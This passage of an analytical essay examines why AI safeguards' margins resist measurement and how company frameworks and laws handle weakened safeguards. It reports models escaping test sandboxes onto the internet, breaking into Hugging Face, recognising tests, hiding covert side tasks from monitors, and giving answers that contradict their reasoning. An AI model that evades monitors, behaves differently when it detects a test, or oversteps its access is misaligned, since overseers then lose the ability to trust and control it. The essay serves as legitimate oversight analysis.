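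Progress since then has been slow. In December 2024 the Department of Energy (2024) told the board that it would miss that month's deadline for the revised standard and a new nuclear safety order. It expected to finish the standard by the end of June 2025. In February 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DOE Standards of Interest to the DNFSB* (2026) still listed the order's issue date as "TBD".

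Meanwhile, in October 2025, the board was about to be down to one member, according to Malone's *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*. Unless the government appointed new members, the board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations by January, although its staff would continue inspecting the sites.

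## AI safety measures whose margins cannot be measured

AI developers publish many figures about their safeguards, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks. These figures describe how a safeguard performs in a test, but the margin it provides against serious harm usually has no number.

Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of the dangerous requests in a test. If someone makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

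1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

A filter that blocks 99.9 per cent would cut this to about 10 per cent. But real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures. A single answer might also be useless, or all that someone needed. To estimate the risk of a disaster from the share blocked, the developer would have to know how many people try, how persistent they are and how much a successful answer helps them.

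The other main safeguards have the same gap between what developers measure and what they rely on. In the table, an agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's filters. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends.

| Safeguard | What developers measure | The margin they rely on | Could anyone see it fall? |
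|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | Scores on set tasks | The distance between what the model can do and what would make serious harm possible | Only until models reach the top of the test |
| Misuse filters | The share of test requests they block | The effort it takes to get dangerous help anyway | Yes, if the developer narrows a filter; not easily, if attackers improve |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The share of staged misbehaviour that monitors catch | The chance that a model's reasoning would reveal a harmful plan | Partly, by comparing models |
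| Containment of agents | Whether known routes out are closed | The number and independence of the barriers | Often, by inspecting the set-up |
| Security of weights | Which controls are in place | What a theft would cost a capable attacker | Yes, if a control disappears; not easily, if attackers improve |
| Alignment training | Behaviour in simulated scenarios | Good behaviour in situations that nobody has simulated | Rarely |

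### Tests that models have outgrown

Anthropic used to give each new Claude model a set of AI research tasks. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that it lacked the skills to speed up AI research dramatically. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the testing report released with the model in July, shows that Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that the model fell short of the company's risk thresholds.

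METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Beyond that point, a large gain in ability may be hard to distinguish from a small one.

Anthropic now relies mainly on the experience of its own staff, who had used Opus 5 extensively and thought it was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research that it could attribute to AI. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the company was "going on vibes". That is a little unfair, since months of real work can reveal weaknesses that a short test misses. But outsiders cannot repeat the assessment,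 and staff who use each new model every day may not notice how much their standards have shifted.

A model's test scores may also not match its performance on practical tasks. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic considered stronger in this field. Anthropic then asked both to plan a protein-design project within 24 hours and a $10,000 budget. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 on its first attempt and none on its second. This result is informative but comes from three runs, and Anthropic used it as part of its case that Opus 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological weapons.

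### Models that recognise a test

Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way elsewhere. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 evaluations, the training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

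However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Further experiments showed that this belief made them act covertly less often. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

This can make a safeguard appear to improve when it has not. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks, but in only 0.1 per cent of the tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the developer will measure:

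0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28 per cent

If the next model behaves no better but recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.15 per cent, and the developer would report that misbehaviour had almost halved.

Anthropic found elevated levels of test awareness in Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models. It used real company code and drew on real working sessions to make its tests more realistic. Anthropic thought test awareness was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

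### Filters that were not running

When a developer deliberately widens or narrows a filter, the direction of the change is clear. Anthropic screens requests for help with cyberattacks in two stages. A quick check of the model's internal activity covers all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. For Opus 5, Anthropic allowed requests to find security flaws in source code, which it had blocked for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, so the filter now stops less. Nobody can say how much less safe this is, because programmers use the same help to fix flaws before attackers find them.

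In September Anthropic moved the other way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's cyber filters, which would continue to block some harmless requests. The company can count those requests, so it can measure how much the extra margin inconveniences its customers, but not how much it protects them.

The share of requests that a filter blocks also does not measure exposure in places where the filter is not running. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also describes an access path that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview,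 without filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all the exposure came from the time it took to notice. Someone needed to compare a list of everywhere the models were running with a list of everywhere the filters were running, because harder tests of the filters would not have revealed where they were missing.

### Reasoning, containment and theft

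Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. Developers can measure how often these monitors catch staged misbehaviour. They also rely on the written reasoning matching what the model goes on to do, which is harder to establish. While training Opus 5, Anthropic saw cases in which the model gave a different answer from the one it had reached in its reasoning.

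This margin may be shrinking. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. By comparing two models in this way, a developer can learn whether monitoring has become harder, but not how likely its monitors are to miss a dangerous plan.

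Monitoring of model behaviour has a related limit. Anthropic's monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around restrictions, or to access a service without permission, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it checked. This figure excludes attempts that the monitoring missed, and their rate is unknown.

Containment is easier to inspect. Developers run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems, and an inspector can check its barriers without knowing how often they will fail. But the inspection has to cover the right places. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models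 with internet access.

Anthropic found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It had used an AI agent to search for those transcripts, but the search missed some, so the scan did not cover them. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company found the missing transcripts and a fourth incident, from January.

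The margin against theft of the weights can fall even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers acquire better tools. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, included a section on the company's notable security controls. Such a list helps readers notice if a control disappears, but it is less useful for judging whether the same controls are still adequate against better-equipped attackers. AI developers are themselves helping to improve attackers' tools. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two complete exploits, and its successor, Opus 5, produced 99.

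### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic tests the results of its alignment training with an automated audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use, a model that did something seriously harmful in 0.15 per cent of tasks would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.9985²⁰⁰⁰) of doing nothing seriously harmful in the audit. If that model handled a million tasks a day, it would do something seriously harmful about 1,500 times a day.

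Anthropic therefore combines the audit with other evidence and rates the remaining risk in words. It rated alignment risk as "very low" in its July 2026 system card for Opus 5 and as "low" in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The change in rating does not show that the newer model is more dangerous.

Both ratings appear to cover Anthropic's models in general, not only the one being released. The July rating was for "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions by the company's models substantially enable, and the September rating was for "catastrophic harm from misalignment". Anthropic was probably describing the same risk in different words, since both cards refer back to its company-wide assessments of misalignment. Read literally, though, the September wording covers fewer outcomes, so a higher rating would be an even larger increase.

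Anthropic had already raised the rating to low in its August Risk Report, so with Opus 5.5 it wrote that its assessment "remains" low. It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cyber evaluations. It had announced the first three incidents on 30 July, six days after releasing Opus 5. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

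According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Raising the rating anyway was reasonable, because the incidents showed that the company knew less about its models' behaviour than it had thought. The January incident happened six months before the company rated the risk as very low for Opus 5, so the margin was not necessarily smaller in August than in July.

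Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, in response to the incidents rather than the new rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release a more powerful internal model but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic later released Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 under the higher rating.

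Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far on the behavioural audit. But when tested as an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The risk rating can worsen even when the audit score improves, because the rating also reflects doubts about what the audit misses.

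Verbal ratings don't show how much a risk has changed. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, after assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it very low but higher than for previous models. In June it used similar words to compare Claude Sonnet 5 with earlier Sonnet models. The assessed risk can evidently rise while the rating stays "very low", so several increases could add up before the label changes. The label can also be wrong by accident. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card from "low" to "very low" to match the main text.

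The August report shows how much such a rating depends on judgement. Anthropic considered it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment it did not know about, but each of its four arguments alone supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments were based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it had trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment.

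Suppose each of the four lines of evidence would miss a severe problem one time in five. If they failed independently, all four would miss it only one time in 625 (0.2⁴). If they shared the same blind spot, all four would miss it one time in five. The strength of the case therefore depends on how independent the lines of evidence are, and nobody can measure their independence any better than they can measure the independence of two pumps in one room.

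### Could better tests supply the missing numbers?

The case for optimism is that developers can replace tests that have become too easy for their models. In one of Anthropic's tasks, models try to speed up the training of a language model. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 achieved almost the same average speed-up, about 70 times and 69 times. Anthropic then made the task harder by starting from code that was already efficient. This version revealed a difference that the first had not, with Mythos 5 achieving a speed-up of about 8 times and Opus 5 about 14 times.

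Developers can also measure how well monitors perform against a model that is trying to evade them. In SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, researchers ask a model to complete a hidden task without being detected. These tests come closer to measuring a margin than a count of real incidents does, because they do not depend on the model choosing to misbehave on its own. Anthropic found that Opus 5 went undetected more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests, and outside evaluators including METR tested the model before release. Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment testing still has limits.

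This is good evidence that parts of a margin can become measurable, but weaker evidence that the whole margin will. A monitor's success rate was measured only on the hidden tasks that researchers thought of, and Anthropic could model scenarios on real incidents only after they had happened. The new tests will also need replacing as models improve, so a measurement that is useful for one generation of models may not be useful for the next.

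*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five AI developers' safety frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable. It argues that companies should publish probabilities even if these are guesses, and points out that NASA does so. NASA's history also shows how unreliable such guesses can be. Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' number was no more reliable than a verbal assurance, but people could see that it differed from the engineers' by a factor of 1,000, which they could not have seen if both groups had written "low".

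Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, doubt that developers should rely so heavily on tests at the time of release. They object that in AI safety cases, developers tend to argue that a system is safe because they could not find problems with it. Aircraft engineers test their designs too, but they argue mainly that they made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. An AI developer could do the same by considering, before it builds a new kind of model, whether improving performance would leave people unable to follow the model's reasoning. If the developer wrote down that it was relying on readable reasoning, its staff could check later models against that record, even without a number.

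## What companies and laws now require when an AI safeguard is weakened

An AI developer can reduce its protection against harm in two ways. It can weaken a safeguard on a system in use, for example by letting a filter pass requests that it used to block, which may increase the danger immediately even if no policy changes. It can also rewrite its frontier safety framework so that it no longer has to have the safeguard. This may make no difference for months, until the developer releases a model that it would have had to hold back under the old framework.

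In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, though the revision did not itself change the company's security measures. The policy includes a standard for protecting the weights of more dangerous models. That standard already did not cover attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic (2026) records that the company amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders in general, along with any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days after making it, the company released the first model to which it applied the standard.

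### Anthropic drops a pledge

In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models were becoming dangerous faster than it could build the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

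That may be true, but a pledge that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead is much easier to keep. The old pledge mattered most when competitors were close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue without adequate safeguards.

In exchange, Anthropic introduced measures that it said would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models. GovAI, a research organisation, welcomed both in its assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not keep, but it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

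An earlier promise had failed because Anthropic could not measure the margin it had promised. Its first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to ensure that tests gave a warning well before larger models became dangerous. About a year later, in October 2024, the company disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions, and it revised the policy to say so.

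Anthropic published eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in about the last three months of that period. Under version 2.2, the board of directors approved changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic logs the changes on its website and in the policy itself. It also published marked-up comparisons for the three small updates after version 3.0, but it lists none for version 3.0 itself, which was a complete rewrite.

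Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval. This is a useful check on the company's claims about its models, but requesting a review does not allow the trust to stop a change.

Even a well-documented change can be hard for outsiders to judge. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The new threshold might fit the danger better and still allow a model that the old one would have ruled out. To check, an outsider would have to apply both thresholds to the same model, using test results that only Anthropic has in full.

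Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, company councils review and approve a response plan when a model's capabilities reach an "alert threshold". A safeguard that weakens while the model stays the same would not trigger this review, although the company also planned to update its safety cases after release.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two overlapping policies. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and Europe. When it published the latter in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach.

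OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes close to requiring a review when a safeguard is weakened. It covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change makes an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples include releasing the weights and letting customers train the model further. Removing a filter would presumably count if the earlier report relied on it. Narrowing the filter is a less clear case, because someone first has to decide whether the report still applies. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model when there is doubt.

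The same group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. That person appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for its advice. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may consult outside experts, but they have no vote under its framework.

OpenAI's framework has a looser rule for safeguards that turn out not to work. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence of this, it will check the information and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for the review and does not require OpenAI to withdraw the model in the meantime. By contrast, a nuclear contractor whose sprinklers fail typically has a fixed number of days to repair them.

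Changes to the framework go through the same group and the same final decision-maker. The 2025 version's list of changes includes a decision to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuously attacking the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses. This reduces a programmatic limit. The reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because a drill can also test whether staff know what to do when a safeguard fails.

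The Frontier Governance Framework has firmer rules on publication. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, and the company presents material ones to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Within 30 days of an update, OpenAI must publish the changes and the reasons for them. The public may therefore learn about a weaker rule only after it has taken effect.

OpenAI has named this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California law. The legal duty to explain changes therefore seems to apply to the document OpenAI wrote for regulators, while the company could change the Preparedness Framework less formally.

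### When a competitor goes first

The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

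Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but no post on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November has a title indicating a new version, so the clause is apparently still in force.

There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's clause. If attackers can get the same help from a competitor's model, a strict filter at OpenAI may do little except send them there, while still blocking programmers and biologists doing legitimate work. The clause's conditions are also stricter than those in many corporate policies, since OpenAI could not use it in secret.

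Two of the conditions require comparing safety margins that nobody can measure. If OpenAI's filter blocked more dangerous requests in a test but the competitor checked its customers' identities more carefully, each could claim to be more protective. The requirement to stay ahead of the competitor prevents a full race to the bottom, but if every developer adopted it, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

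Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group reviews an ordinary deployment, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore help justify weaker ones at OpenAI without the company invoking the clause or making the public acknowledgement the clause requires.

### Twelve frameworks compared

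*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' written safety commitments against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a reason and supporting quotations for each score. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

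A developer that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so the newness of the field does not fully explain the low scores. The gap between the combined best practices and the median was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The combined best practices would have scored 75 per cent there, but the median was 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

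Stelling and colleagues found that every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and that many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that anyone could check. They also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a developer had made a sensible adjustment or backed away from its commitment.

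The scores are best read as a comparison of documents, since a company may do more or less than it promises. The study checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The scoring also involved judgement, and someone who preferred a different model of risk management might rank the companies differently. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI developers' risk management, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was also lead author on the proposal they based their criteria on. The study predates Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so its scores do not cover them.

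### Europe's safety margin

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

The code uses the term "safety margin" and requires a developer to include one when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that someone evades or switches off. The code does not require a number, so the developer decides how large a margin is appropriate and then judges whether the model is within it.

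As an example of applying a safety margin, OpenAI says it may treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold if it can't rule out that it has. This burden of proof makes the company act earlier, but it doesn't measure how much protection the resulting safeguards provide or how much a later change would remove.

Developers must also keep a report on each model's risks and the reasons for accepting them, and must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons have been "materially undermined". If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must complete a new risk assessment before putting the changed version on the market. The Commission's AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve the change first.

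Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a review before someone weakens a safeguard. But it lets the developer decide which changes are material, and a developer could argue that a separate filter is not part of the model. A long series of small changes might never seem material, for the same reasons that the Department of Energy's contractors were hard to supervise.

Developers must also carry out a check every six months for their most capable models. In its account of this duty, OpenAI says it will not consider an update to the report necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Yet a safeguard can weaken without any change in the model, for example if attackers share a reliable way around a filter. The general duty to update the report would still apply, but only once OpenAI recognised that the old reasons no longer held.

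The most promising requirement is that OpenAI's justification for accepting a risk must include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". A developer could use this to set precise triggers for review, for example by writing that its case depends on monitors being able to read a model's reasoning, or on two filters not sharing a training set. Staff would then know that they must review the case if either condition stops holding, even if nobody can calculate the effect.

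The code treats rewriting the framework separately. The developer must record how and why it changed the framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change to the framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't need anyone outside the company to approve the change.

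The law deals with weakened safeguards mostly by holding developers to the promises in their own frameworks. A company that quietly removes a filter described in its framework may be in breach. Stelling and colleagues report that fines can reach $1 million per violation, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If the framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, removing the filter may not be a breach. A company can also avoid a breach by changing the framework first.

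SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. Each developer's framework must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so developers help determine when a new report is required. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death or injury, although one covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control. A filter that was off for several weeks without anyone being hurt would probably not qualify.

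New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach of relying on published frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 would add yearly audits from 2028. An auditor could find differences between a developer's promises and its practice that the company had missed or preferred not to disclose. To notice safeguards that had weakened gradually, the auditor would also have to compare each year's framework with earlier ones.

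### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The company also introduced stricter isolation and continuous security testing.

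A second problem arose within weeks, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Its Preparedness Framework called for halting development of a critical model until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, but the 2025 version did not specify any. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it when it had to decide what to do about Astra.

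OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

The restart depended on meeting requirements rather than reaching a date. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. One requirement was closer monitoring of advanced models that use external tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this monitoring added about 20 per cent to the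 computing needed. The change therefore went beyond paperwork, but OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether its work met them.

Despite the new controls, a model in training exploited a configuration mistake on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

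OpenAI has since built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a research model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself fails, frontier research models stop running until it recovers, so a broken safeguard halts the work instead of leaving it unprotected. The harder part is noticing the problem. In August OpenAI's monitoring was designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert took that long and someone acted on it immediately, detection would account for about 98 per cent of the delay:

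1,800 / (1,800 + 35) ≈ 98 per cent

OpenAI also requires every task in which a model acts as an agent to have an approved safety justification before it can run in Control Room. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as a goal, because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

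By November a model needed a safety review before moving to each new stage, from research to internal use to release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a board committee oversees the process. The word "may" means that moving to a new stage does not automatically trigger the group's review.

On 16 November, after training had resumed, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months examining claims, including whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the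 arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors can publish their conclusions, which should make it harder for OpenAI to ignore them, but the announced terms do not give the assessors the power to stop a training run.

Anthropic also decided on its own to pause external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training. Since version 3.1, its policy has stated that the company remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Anthropic separately delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Neither company needed an outside body's permission to resume.

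OpenAI has pointed out that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. It now proposes common rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient each time their models are about to cross a set capability limit. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. The rules would also apply only when a model becomes more capable, so they would not cover a developer that weakens the safeguards on a model it has already released.

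These are the main triggers in the company policies and laws described above, leaving out the New York and Illinois measures that have yet to take effect:

| What changes | Rule | What triggers it | Who reviews | Before or after | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A deployment change makes an earlier report inapplicable | Safety Advisory Group, then the chief executive | Before | Results and safeguards for major deployments |
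| Safeguard | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Evidence that a safeguard is not working | OpenAI | After | Nothing specified |
| Safeguard | OpenAI's competitor clause | A competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Before | An acknowledgement and supporting information |
| Safeguard | EU Code of Practice | The reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Before, for a deliberate change to the model; otherwise after | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
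| Safeguard | California's SB 53 | The developer releases a new or substantially modified model | The developer | Before or at release | A report on the model |
| Policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Any change to the policy | The board, consulting the trust (under version 2.2) | Before | The new text and a list of changes |
| Policy | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | A material update | A board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board | Not specified | Changes and reasons within 30 days |
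| Policy | EU Code of Practice | Any update to the framework | The developer, which sends it to the AI Office | After, within five business days | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Policy | California's SB 53 | A material change to the framework | The developer | After | The new text and reasons within 30 days |

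## How each view would handle a weakened AI safeguard

Suppose an AI developer uses its own agents for programming and research. A second model, the monitor, reads every session in which an agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that changes files. If an agent does something dangerous, the monitor pauses it and alerts the staff. To save money, the developer now wants the monitor to read only a random quarter of these sessions.

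The change is hypothetical, but the starting point resembles OpenAI's practice. By November 2026 the company was monitoring all internal deployments in which its models used tools, and it estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to its computing. If the same is true for this developer, and the computing used for monitoring is proportional to the number of sessions read, reading a quarter of sessions instead of all of them would cut total computing from 120 units to 105, or by 12.5 per cent.

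The loss is harder to calculate. Suppose the monitor recognises 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions it reads. If it reads them all, it misses 10 per cent. If it reads a quarter, it catches 22.5 per cent (0.25 × 90) and misses 77.5 per cent, nearly eight times as many. But an agent with a bad habit would give the monitor several chances. If the agent does the same dangerous thing in ten sessions, and the monitor's misses are independent, the chance of catching it at least once is:

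1 − 0.775¹⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

Reading a random quarter would therefore reveal most habits but would usually fail to stop a single disastrous act. Nobody can say how much safety margin the developer would lose, because it isn't known whether habits or single acts are the greater danger.

### Five answers to one request

If every visible reduction needs outside approval, the developer must seek approval because the monitor would read fewer sessions. The developer would describe the current and proposed arrangements and give its reasons for the change, but would not have to estimate the risk. It would need approval even if it strengthened the agents' sandbox at the same time, just as a Department of Energy contractor still needed approval despite adding sprinklers. The reviewer might approve the change.

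If only written limits matter, the answer depends on what the developer has written. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a developer might specify, including that an AI assistant "will monitor activity" and flag suspected violations to a member of staff. A developer with that commitment could argue that reading a quarter of the sessions is still monitoring, and approve the change itself. If it had promised to read every tool-using session, it would need approval.

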